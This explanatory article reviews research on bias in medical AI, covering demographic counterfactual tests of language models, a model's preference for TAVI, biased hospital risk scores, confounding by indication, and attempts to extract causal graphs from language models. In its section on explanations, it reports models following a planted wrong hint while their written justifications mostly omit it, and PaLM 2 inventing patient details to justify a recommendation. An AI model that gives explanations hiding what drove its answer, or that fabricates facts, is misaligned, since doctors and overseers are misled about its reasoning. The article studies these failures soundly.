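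Most of the models also recommended an assessment for the back-pain patient labelled "heterosexual", and the same happened in three of the other four examples listed in the preprint. Part of the effect therefore comes from mentioning sexual orientation at all, perhaps because medical notes usually mention it when it seems relevant. This part is included in the measured bias against gay patients when they are compared with the unlabelled control, but not when they are compared with heterosexual patients, so both comparisons are worth reporting. In the preprint, LGBTQIA+ patients still received the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients.

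The income result may come from the training text. Doctors order more scans for patients who can pay for them, so descriptions of wealthy patients probably mention more scans. A model that predicts such text well will recommend what similar patients usually get, which may differ from what the patient needs.

### Tests with weaker or opposite results

In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models came closer to reversing the familiar pattern, in which doctors give less attention to women and ethnic minorities, than to repeating it. They took real emergency department records and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models then rated the resulting 2,280 cases from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

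The largest differences were between particular combinations of sex and race. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05, so the women would have been seen sooner. Three models rated men and women significantly differently, and all three gave women higher priority on average. GPT-4o showed no significant effect of sex, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined.

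In Lee and colleagues' table, two of the seven models show no significant bias, and white men come last in three, once tied with Asian men. The text of the paper, however, says that every model showed significant bias and that white men came last in all of them. The researchers can't explain the preferences, but they suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases.

These findings are compatible with Wong's. Women may get slightly higher priority on average but much lower priority for one set of symptoms that suggests a typically female disorder. An average over many complaints would hide the lower priority, so it is weak evidence about any single complaint.

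*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 synthetic clinic cases, each presented with 33 labels and an unlabelled control. The group differences it highlights again all concern mental health referrals, rather than endoscopy or other tests. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for the control, and 1.49 times as high for low-income patients. If the control rate were 20%, the rate for homeless Black patients would be 29%, which is a noticeable difference but far smaller than six- or sevenfold.

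Chang and colleagues found no clear overall difference in how often models answered inappropriately when a prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. Working with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health, they wrote 38 questions and patient notes, 21 of which mentioned such an identity. Medically trained reviewers judged 43–62% of the answers to these prompts inappropriate, depending on the model, compared with 47–65% for the other prompts. The most common fault in both groups was inaccuracy. The reviewers did flag bias more often when the prompt mentioned an identity. For instance, when a man had a runny nose and a cough, Claude 3 Haiku gave his male sexual partners as a reason to consider COVID-19. With so few prompts, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the overall rate.

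In another answer, GPT-4o recommended an electrocardiogram for a healthy student athlete, in part because he was interested in cardiology, an irrelevant detail unrelated to sexuality or gender. Models can give too much weight to any detail in a prompt, so a counterfactual test would be more informative if it also varied details with no social meaning. If a hobby changed the advice as much as a patient's race did, the problem would be sensitivity to irrelevant facts in general.

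### One treatment over another

A model can also favour a treatment regardless of who the patient is. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied 80 real patients at a Berlin heart centre with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or insert a new one through a blood vessel, a procedure called transcatheter aortic valve implantation (TAVI). European guidelines generally favour surgery for patients under 75 with a low surgical risk. The hospital's team of heart specialists had chosen surgery for 24 patients and TAVI for 56.

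The researchers asked nine language models to choose for each patient, ten times over. They measured preference with a frequency bias index:

index = number of patients for whom the model chose TAVI ÷ number for whom the specialists did

A value above 1 means the model chose TAVI too often. A model that chose it for 70 patients would score 70/56 = 1.25, and one that chose it for all 80 would score 80/56 = 1.43. When the models worked from the original medical reports, scores ranged from 0.95 to 1.51, and every model except BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical text, scored clearly above 1. The top score exceeds 1.43, presumably because of how the study handled answers that chose neither treatment.

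The index measures only whether the totals match. A model could choose TAVI for all 24 surgical patients and for 32 of the others, score a perfect 1, and be wrong about 48 of the 80. So Roeschl and colleagues also measured agreement on individual patients with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Choosing TAVI for everyone would be correct for 70% of these patients but give a kappa of 0. The best model with the original reports, DeepSeek-R1, had a kappa of 0.22.

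The specialists chose surgery for one patient, a 56-year-old man with an estimated surgical risk of 0.55%. Google's PaLM 2 recommended TAVI on the grounds that he was at high risk. When the researchers added a summary of the guidelines to the prompt, it recommended TAVI for a 56-year-old with the same risk score, citing severe frailty and an earlier heart operation, neither of which was in his records. These false details would have made TAVI the correct choice under the guidelines.

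Roeschl and colleagues suggest that the internet contains far more writing about TAVI than about surgery and that models learned their preference from it, though they did not count such texts. Their other experiments suggest that this only partly explains the preference. When doctors replaced the long reports with short summaries of the relevant facts, the preference for TAVI generally weakened. With the guidelines added to the summaries, the index ranged from 0.46 to 1.23. The highest kappa rose to 0.63. Adding the guidelines to the original reports had made little difference to most models.

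A preference learned from text may therefore matter most when a model can't find the facts that should decide the case. Similarly, the eating-disorder study found that a patient's race had little effect when the symptoms were clear. TAVI was the more common choice in this hospital, so a model that defaulted to it would usually have been right. But that default could have harmed the younger, healthier patients for whom TAVI was the wrong treatment.

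The models in this study are now old, and having the reports in German may have made the task harder. Eighty patients were also too few to test whether the preference for TAVI differed between groups. Researchers are only starting to study other influences on treatment advice. In November 2026, Mount Sinai announced a study that found drug advertisements can influence AI treatment recommendations.

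A patient's insurance status can also affect a model's advice. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often than insured ones and rated women's need for pain medication lower than men's.

### Simulated cases and real patients

A counterfactual pair isolates the effect of a group label on advice, but in a hospital the patient's group can also affect the rest of the notes. If doctors order fewer tests for poorer patients, those patients' records will contain fewer abnormal results, and a model may rate them as less urgent even if the notes don't mention income. The notes are then a mediator between the patient's group and the model's advice. A test that keeps the notes identical misses this effect, so a model that passes could still give poorer patients worse advice in practice.

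Simulated cases can also exaggerate a label's effect. Chang and colleagues point out that many tests put the label in the opening words, as in "a 30-year-old lesbian patient", where it may have more influence. Real notes would usually mention sexual orientation there only if it seemed relevant. But Roeschl and colleagues' results suggest that models rely more on their default assumptions when the notes are long and messy, so realistic records might worsen some biases.

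Language models wrote many of the test cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the 500 cases in Omar and colleagues' preprint, and two doctors checked 200 of them. OpenAI's o1 wrote the gastroenterology cases. Such cases are probably tidier and more typical than real ones, because a short paragraph with a clear main complaint has none of the contradictory histories and missing results that make triage difficult.

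The required answer format also matters. Wong's models had to give a diagnosis and an action without first asking questions. A nurse could ask about the patient's weight, which affects the risk of idiopathic intracranial hypertension, or arrange an eye examination. Wong suggests that a model that could ask questions might rely less on the patient's sex, but the study did not test this.

None of these studies followed patients who received the advice. To estimate how many tumours might be missed because of Claude's 90-point gap between men and women at age 25, researchers would need to know how many young women with these symptoms consult a model, how many follow its advice and how much longer they then wait for a scan.

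## Why every predictive model is biased, and why a language model's bias is harder to see

Hospitals used computer models to predict illness and death long before language models existed, and those models were biased too. A predictive model takes known facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and estimates something unknown, such as the chance of dying. Developers fit it to the records of earlier patients, so its errors depend on

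- which patients are in the records
- which outcome the developers chose to predict
- how staff measured and wrote down the facts
- what care the patients received.

More records of the same kind don't correct any of this, just as more text of the same kind doesn't correct a skewed corpus.

### Cost in place of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these algorithms using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

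The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, and the hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs that year were $5,147 and white patients' were $4,995.

But the programme was meant for ill people, and cost is an imperfect measure of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore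 understated how ill Black patients were.

The abstract states that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, based on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. When the researchers trained new algorithms, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when they predicted cost and 26.7% Black when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions. A realistic correction therefore nearly doubles the share but leaves it well below 46.5%.

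Doctors could also refer patients with lower scores, but this offset little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Changing the algorithm reduced the bias more. Its manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to make it predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

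### Why asthma seemed protective

Past care can mislead a model even when it is trained to predict the right outcome. In the mid-1990s, an American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one method produced simple rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

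The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records therefore showed a low Pr(death | asthma). But to decide whom to send home, a hospital needs Pr(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which is much higher. A hospital that used the first figure in place of the second would have sent asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had kept their death rate low.

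The project's most accurate models were neural networks, an early form of the technology behind language models. On one set of patients, a neural network had an 86% chance of giving a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact a weight and adds them up. The team still chose logistic regression. It had learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing the weight. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers could have corrected that too, but they could not see what other dangerous patterns the networks contained.

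Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to build a more flexible model that was still readable. It scores each of 46 facts separately, adds scores for ten pairs of facts, and displays each score as a graph. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed and which may have the same explanation. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on these patients, so making it readable did not require giving up accuracy.

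The graphs also showed a problem with how staff had recorded patient data. Staff had entered a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, meaning that nobody had measured it or that they had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for one kidney test, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. It had learned partly from the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

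Even when a model is readable, its reader must know enough to recognize a false pattern. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a plausible false pattern might have gone unnoticed. Deleting asthma from the model may not remove its influence either, because when developers retrain the model, the scores for related facts, such as wheezing, can change to compensate.

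### What "every" means

Whether the pneumonia model is biased depends on its use. In the talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatic patients under the care they normally get, and the model predicts this correctly.

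"Every predictive model is biased" is therefore true in a limited sense. Every model reflects the particular patients, outcomes, records and care in its data, and its predictions will be systematically wrong for some other group or purpose. This doesn't mean that every prediction is wrong, that all models are equally biased or that bias can't be reduced. The cost algorithm, for example, predicted cost with little bias.

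There is also a mathematical reason a model can't satisfy everyone. For example, a hypothetical test could give people a high or low score for a disease that is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| Group and score | People | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| A, low | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| B, high | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| B, low | 80 | 8 | 10% |

The score is calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same chance of illness in both groups. But it misses 4 of the 40 ill people in group A (10%) and 8 of the 20 in group B (40%). Adjusting the scores to equalise these error rates would make a high score imply different chances of illness in the two groups. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in a 2018 paper (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that a model can meet both standards only in special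 cases, such as when it makes no errors or the disease is equally common in both groups. Anyone who calls a model unbiased therefore has to specify the standard they are using.

### A helpful drug with a higher death rate

Doctors' past treatment choices can also make a good treatment look harmful, as in the earlier aspirin example. Suppose a hospital has 100 severe and 100 mild cases of a disease. A drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 patients with severe cases and 20 with mild ones.

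| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients die more often because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, and the confounder here is severity. If all 200 patients took the drug, 35 would die (30 + 5), and if none did, 50 would die (40 + 10). Pr(death | do(drug)) is therefore 17.5%, while Pr(death | drug), the death rate among patients who actually took it, is 25%.

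Suppose that each patient's doctor writes a short note, and a language model learns from the notes. If the notes don't mention severity, the best predictor of the text will give "died" a probability of 25% after a note that mentions the drug and 16% after one that doesn't. If every note states the severity, the model can learn the four separate death rates, which show that the drug helps. Real notes state the severity only some of the time.

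Predicting deaths is also different from choosing a treatment. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, defines the treatment problem as finding the rule for choosing treatments that makes the expected value of U(T, X) as large as possible. Here X is what the doctor knows about the patient, T is the treatment, and U is how good the result is for the patient. A model that imitates medical notes instead minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its choices and the doctors' choices, and U appears nowhere in that calculation. In the example, the difference would cost lives:

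| How a model chooses | Deaths among the 200 patients |
|---|---|
| It avoids the drug because treated patients die more often | 50 |
| It gives the drug as often as the doctors did | 41 |
| It gives the drug to everyone it helps | 35 |

Imitation is better than misreading the death rates, but it repeats the doctors' failure to treat most of the mild cases.

Post-training on people's preferences gives a model a measure of value, but as Weisenthal points out, that measure is how much users like an answer. A patient and an insurance agent may prefer different answers to the same question, although the best treatment for the patient doesn't change. Developers can also test different answers on users and learn from their reactions, but it would be unethical to test treatments on patients in the same way.

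Randomised trials assign a drug by chance, which breaks the link between how ill patients are and whether they get the drug. A model that has learned a trial's result can therefore recommend the drug for mild cases even if most doctors don't. Weisenthal calls the apparent skill of a model that imitates medical notes a "facade", which may be fair for a model trained only on notes but is too harsh for one also trained on trial reports. Weisenthal accepts that chatbots may help doctors search the medical literature, but adds that "a chatbot cannot search literature that does not exist". Where no trial has been done, a model relies mostly on doctors' habits and uncontrolled comparisons.

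### A risk score and a language model side by side

Risk scores and language models both inherit bias from past data, but the bias is usually easier to find in a risk score. The table compares the readable pneumonia model with a typical commercial language model.

| | Pneumonia risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 14,199 adults with pneumonia | No defined set of patients |
| Inputs | 46 listed facts | Anything in the prompt, including names and wording |
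| Target | Death from pneumonia | The next token, then answers that raters prefer |
| Weights | 56 scores, each shown as a graph | Billions of numbers, few with a known meaning |
| Calibration | A total score of −2 means a 12% chance of death, which researchers can check against actual deaths | Usually advice in words, with no probability to check |
| Data | Patient records that the developers can inspect | Trillions of tokens, which most developers keep secret |

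The scores in the pneumonia model are log odds, so anyone can calculate a prediction by hand. A patient at average risk has a total score of about −2.2, or a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old alone adds about 0.35, which raises the chance to 14%, while a temperature above 41.5°C alone adds at least 1, which raises it to at least 23%. A doctor who disagrees with one of these scores can change it, but the same correction isn't possible in a language model because no single number in it represents asthma.

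Having a defined target also helped Obermeyer and colleagues find the cause of the bias. They knew the algorithm predicted cost, so they could compare cost with illness and then replace the target. A language model learns every medical claim by predicting the next token, so its developers can't fix one claim by choosing a better target for it.

Not every risk score is open to inspection, though. Obermeyer and colleagues say that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary and that they had unusual access to this one. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, their study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and eight leading health insurers declined to comment. Some language models, such as Olmo 3, are more open than most commercial scores. But even when a language model's data and weights are published, no one, including its developers,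 can read the model the way they can read 56 graphs.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

A language model, unlike a risk score, can give a written explanation of its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what led to the answer. Next-word training doesn't ensure that an explanation is faithful, because the model produces the explanation in the same way as the answer.

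One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to remove a detail the explanation cites and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model listed its reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question behind each one. When the researchers blacked out a single quotation, the answer changed only about 10% of the time.

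This doesn't show that the other 90% of the steps were irrelevant. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so a careful doctor could also reach the same answer with any one of them missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a lower bound.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. Right answers changed less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%). They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Chance could also explain part of the difference. One of the models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question, so some answers would probably have changed whatever the researchers removed. Models are likely to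 be least consistent on the questions they get wrong.

The study also warns against using one model to confirm another. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the concepts in their explanations were the same. The warning is sensible, but the 8.8% figure probably exaggerates the disagreement. A single model's explanations shared only 3–14% of their concepts from one run to the next, which suggests the comparison often counted different wordings of an idea as different ideas.

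A model's explanation can also fail to reflect details in the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed important details in medical questions, such as the patient's sex. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning was still about the acute form, and its answer stayed the same. Across the models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Two doctors checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. An explanation may also leave out a detail because it doesn't matter. The mountain sickness case is more worrying because the reasoning was about the wrong disease. Most of the models were small or old, so stronger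 ones may do better.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know what changed the answer because they added it themselves. Afolabi and colleagues gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65–74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A doctor who read the explanations would often have seen a medical argument for an answer that came from the hint.

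Not every irrelevant cue had this effect. In another experiment, the worked examples in the prompt always had the correct answer in position B, but the models rarely chose B when it was wrong. The cue therefore had little influence that their explanations could have left out.

Explanations can leave out a patient's or doctor's demographic group in the same way. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) found that a model's explanation may not mention race even when race affected its output. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended doctors with female, Hispanic, South Asian or Black names one to three percentage points more often than those with white male names. They also favoured the doctor listed first, and their stated reasons never mentioned either effect.

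In that study, patients' ratings and the doctor's fee influenced recommendations far more than names did, so an explanation that cited the ratings and fee was probably right about most individual recommendations. An effect of one to three points is visible only when researchers compare many recommendations, so even a faithful explanation of a single answer might not reveal it.

Explanations can also introduce bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may give two patients the same diagnosis but add, for only one of them, an assumption about lifestyle, sensitivity to pain or willingness to take medicine. A test that compares only the diagnoses would miss this, although the assumption could affect how a doctor treats the patient.

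### Questioning a model at will

Almost anyone can test a language model for bias, which is much harder to do with doctors or hospital scores. A doctor who saw the same case thirty times with only the patient's sex changed would soon notice, but a language model can answer each version in a new conversation, with no memory of the others. Researchers have used these counterfactual pairs to collect more than a million recommendations, and they don't need the developer's permission, its data or the model's weights. To test a hospital algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the hospital's records and the algorithm's scores for tens of thousands of patients.

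*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews many tests for bias in language models and concludes that most find it, although they measure different things. In one test, adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of six models' answers. Few doctors or commercial risk scores have been tested on this scale, so in this respect a language model's bias is easier to see than theirs.

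But a test can reveal only the biases it was designed to detect. A doctor who reads through the 56 graphs of the pneumonia model will reach the one for asthma even without suspecting a problem there, whereas someone testing a language model has to think of asthma first, then write cases with and without it. Most tests vary race, sex or income because researchers already suspect bias there. These tests would not reveal that a model favours the first doctor on a list unless someone also changed the order.

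A difference in a model's answers could come from the training text, raters' preferences or the wording of the prompt, and the model's own explanation of the cause is not reliable. Asking about variables one pair at a time, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, at least makes the search for bias depend less on guesses about where it is.

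## How to draw a causal graph out of a language model

To find the causal graph that a model's answers imply, researchers choose a list of variables, question the model about them and turn its answers into arrows between the variables. They usually compare the result with a graph drawn by specialists. The graph can include only variables on the list, so if the list contains race but not income, the graph can't show an effect of race that passes through income. Researchers have had models score opposing sentences, asked them directly what causes what, and inferred their assumptions from how they compare invented patients.

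### Scoring opposing sentences

Long and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on four small graphs of well-known medical relationships, about alcohol, cancer, diabetes and obesity, which they treated as correct. For every ordered pair of variables, they wrote one sentence that implied an arrow, in the form "smoking increases the risk of developing lung cancer", and one that implied no arrow. GPT-3 scored both sentences, and they counted the arrow as present if the first scored higher. Accuracy is the share of possible arrows that GPT-3 correctly classified as present or absent.

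They then put a source in front of each sentence, as in "According to medical doctors, ...", and measured accuracy again.

| Graph | No source | "Big Pharma" | "Medical studies" | "Medical doctors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Cancer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Obesity | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Citing doctors made the alcohol graph much more accurate and the diabetes graph much less accurate. Citing "Big Pharma" lowered accuracy for every graph except alcohol. The obesity graph scored 0.42 with the verb phrase "increases the likelihood", 0.58 with "causes" and 0.75 with "increases the risk". For alcohol, "increases the likelihood" was the best of the three. More specific wording raised accuracy when "excessive alcohol consumption" replaced "alcohol", but lowered it when "smoking 100 cigarettes a day" replaced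 "cigarette smoking".

This test is too small to show which wording is best. All the scores for alcohol are multiples of a sixth, which suggests a graph with three variables and six possible arrows, so the jump from 0.33 to 0.83 would be three more correct answers. But the results do show that GPT-3 had no single graph to find. Next-word training fits the frequencies in each context separately, and the training text continues differently after "according to medical doctors" than after "according to Big Pharma".

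Long and colleagues called their results encouraging because at least one wording for each graph scored well above 50%, the score expected from random guessing. This is a weak standard, because a program that always answers "no arrow" would score at least 50%. A graph without loops can contain at most one arrow per pair of variables, which is half of the possible arrows. On the earlier smoking graph, which has four of twelve possible arrows, the program would score 67%. Several of GPT-3's scores were lower than that, and its score of 33% is lower than the program would get on any graph without loops.

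### Asking outright

Later models can answer questions directly. In *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o, Llama and OpenBioLLM, a model fine-tuned on medical text, in two fields. The first was pregnancy, with nine risk factors (such as age, race, weight and smoking) and four complications (such as pre-eclampsia and preterm birth). The second was children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, life support that does the work of the heart and lungs, with seven risk factors (such as low blood pressure) and one outcome, neurological injury. Specialists drew a graph for each field.

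In one version of the test, the prompt described the patients, defined two variables and asked whether there was a causal edge from the first to the second. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No", and "No" also covered cases where the answer is unknown. Asking about every ordered pair takes 56 questions for the 8 life support variables (8 × 7) and 156 for the 13 pregnancy variables (13 × 12). In the other version, one prompt defined all the variables and asked for every direct causal relation, with reasons.

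Mathur and colleagues gave each prompt five times and built a graph from the combined answers. They added the arrows that appeared in the most runs first, skipped any arrow that would close a loop, and broke ties alphabetically. If a model always answered both that A causes B and that B causes A, the direction in the final graph depended on how the variables were spelled.

Such contradictions were common when the models answered one pair at a time. For life support, Llama's combined answers contained 46 of the 56 possible arrows. A loop-free graph with eight variables can have at most 28, and the researchers had to drop 20. For pregnancy, they dropped 39 of OpenBioLLM's 99 arrows. Claude's answers for life support produced only four arrows and no loops. Most of the loops disappeared when the models received the whole list of variables at once, although the researchers still had to drop 7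 of Llama's 25 arrows for life support.

Dropping arrows produces a usable graph but hides the cases where the model affirmed both directions, which a test for bias should record. In those cases, the model may have learned only that two things go together, or it may tend to agree with any claim, as the older models in Feng and colleagues' experiments did.

### Measuring how far a graph is from the experts'

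Mathur and colleagues compared graphs in three ways, two of which were the structural Hamming distance and the number of spurious edges. The structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the model's graph into the experts'. Spurious edges are arrows that are in the model's graph but not in the experts'.

The structural intervention distance counts the errors a model's graph can cause in estimating the effects of interventions. A researcher with unlimited patient data could estimate the effect of one variable on another by adjusting for the variables the graph shows as direct causes of the first. The distance is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which this method can give a wrong answer.

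Suppose, to simplify, that infection causes fever and fever causes sweating, with no other arrows. Each of these graphs contains one mistake:

| Mistake in the model's graph | Hamming distance | Spurious edges | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds infection → sweating | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out fever → sweating | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverses infection → fever | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The added arrow does no harm by this last measure, because it only makes the researcher adjust for one more variable than necessary. If the arrow from fever to sweating is missing, the graph shows no cause of sweating, so the researcher adjusts for nothing and makes two errors, concluding from the associations that sweating affects both fever and infection. If the arrow from infection to fever is reversed, the researcher concludes that fever causes infection and that infection affects neither fever nor sweating.

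The intervention distance is useful for planning a treatment, but it is a poor measure of bias on its own. Any loop-free graph that contains all the true arrows has a distance of zero, however many false ones it contains. A model's graph could include a false arrow from ethnicity to every disease on the list and still have a distance of zero.

### How the six models did

Each cell in this table gives the Hamming distance, the intervention distance and the number of spurious edges, in that order. Lower is better for all three.

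| Model | Life support, pair by pair | Life support, whole graph | Pregnancy, pair by pair | Pregnancy, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6 / 6 / 1 | 4 / 5 / 4 | 23 / 63 / 6 | 17 / 44 / 9 |
| DeepSeek | 9 / 7 / 7 | 6 / 0 / 6 | 23 / 56 / 10 | 21 / 50 / 10 |
| Gemini | 21 / 8 / 18 | 9 / 10 / 9 | 32 / 49 / 21 | 16 / 38 / 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 / 14 / 6 | 8 / 15 / 6 | 25 / 45 / 15 | 20 / 53 / 5 |
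| Llama | 24 / 17 / 23 | 14 / 12 / 13 | 45 / 52 / 41 | 26 / 53 / 11 |
| OpenBioLLM | 23 / 11 / 22 | 9 / 19 / 5 | 43 / 35 / 38 | 32 / 54 / 22 |

Mathur and colleagues conclude that the models did notably better when given the whole list. The Hamming distance supports this, since it fell in all 12 comparisons, but the intervention distance, which they describe as the more meaningful measure, rose in six. A model that answers yes to nearly every pair seldom leaves out a true edge, so its graph can have a low intervention distance despite many spurious edges. For pregnancy, the lowest intervention distance, 35, belongs to OpenBioLLM's pair-by-pair graph, which had 38 spurious edges.

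DeepSeek's whole graph for life support shows the same effect in a milder form. It contained all the experts' arrows plus six others, so its intervention distance was zero. The arrow counts imply that the experts drew eight arrows, so an empty graph would have a Hamming distance of 8, which is better than the distances for the whole graphs of Gemini, Llama and OpenBioLLM.

The models had still learned something useful. Mathur and colleagues ran three standard programs that search patient data for causal graphs and use no medical knowledge. For pregnancy, the programs' intervention distances were between 81 and 92, worse than any of the models'. For life support, the best program had a distance of about 15 and found hardly any arrows.

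### Correcting the graph with patient data

Mathur and colleagues then tried to repair the models' graphs. They removed arrows that ran backwards in time and deleted others when doing so improved a score:

score = how well the graph fits the patient data − a penalty for complexity

This worked fairly well for life support, where the number of spurious edges across the six whole graphs fell by about 60%. For pregnancy it fell by about 20%, and five of the six graphs got a worse intervention distance because the procedure also deleted correct edges.

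The researchers suggest that the amount of public discussion explains the contrast. Google Scholar returned 2.7 million results for the pregnancy topic and 34,000 for the one on life support. They argue that when a model was trained on little text about a topic, its false arrows are more likely to connect things that aren't correlated, and patient data can expose them. The larger literature on pregnancy includes both high- and low-quality writing, so a model may have picked up specific claims that are not credible or don't apply to the women in the study. Some of the resulting false arrows would match a real correlation, and data on correlations can't remove them.

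This fits what is known about repetition and causal claims, but it remains a conjecture. Nobody counted the relevant statements in any training text, and the two fields differ in other ways, including sample size. The pregnancy data covered 3,856 women, and the life-support data covered 71 children. In the usual form of such a score, the penalty for each extra number in the model is half the logarithm of the number of patients, so it rises from 2.1 for 71 patients to 4.1 for 3,856. The evidence for a real correlation of a given strength grows 54-fold over the same range. The score will therefore delete almost any arrow based on a weak correlation, true or false, when there are 71 patients, but will keep many of them when there are 3,856. Sample size alone could explain why false arrows remained in the pregnancy graphs. Repeating the pregnancy test on random groups of 71 women would help to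 distinguish between the two explanations.

The experts gave two causes of high blood pressure at the start of pregnancy, age and physical activity. Gemini's corrected graph had both, and also race, body mass index, polycystic ovary syndrome (a hormonal disorder) and a family history of high blood pressure. Mathur and colleagues accept that some of these additions may be genuine causes that the experts left out, while others may skip an intermediate step that is missing from the graph. Whether an arrow from race can be correct depends on what one takes the arrow to mean.

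A newer model did much better on the same pregnancy data. Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals*, asked GPT-5.2 for the whole graph. It found nearly all the experts' arrows, but about half the arrows it drew were not in the experts' graph. Its average intervention distance was 8.8, compared with 38 for the best whole graph in the earlier study. The prompt ruled out impossible arrows in advance, which helped, but Llama 3.3 had the same help and scored 47.4. Correcting GPT-5.2's graph with patient data again made it worse, raising the intervention distance to 21.

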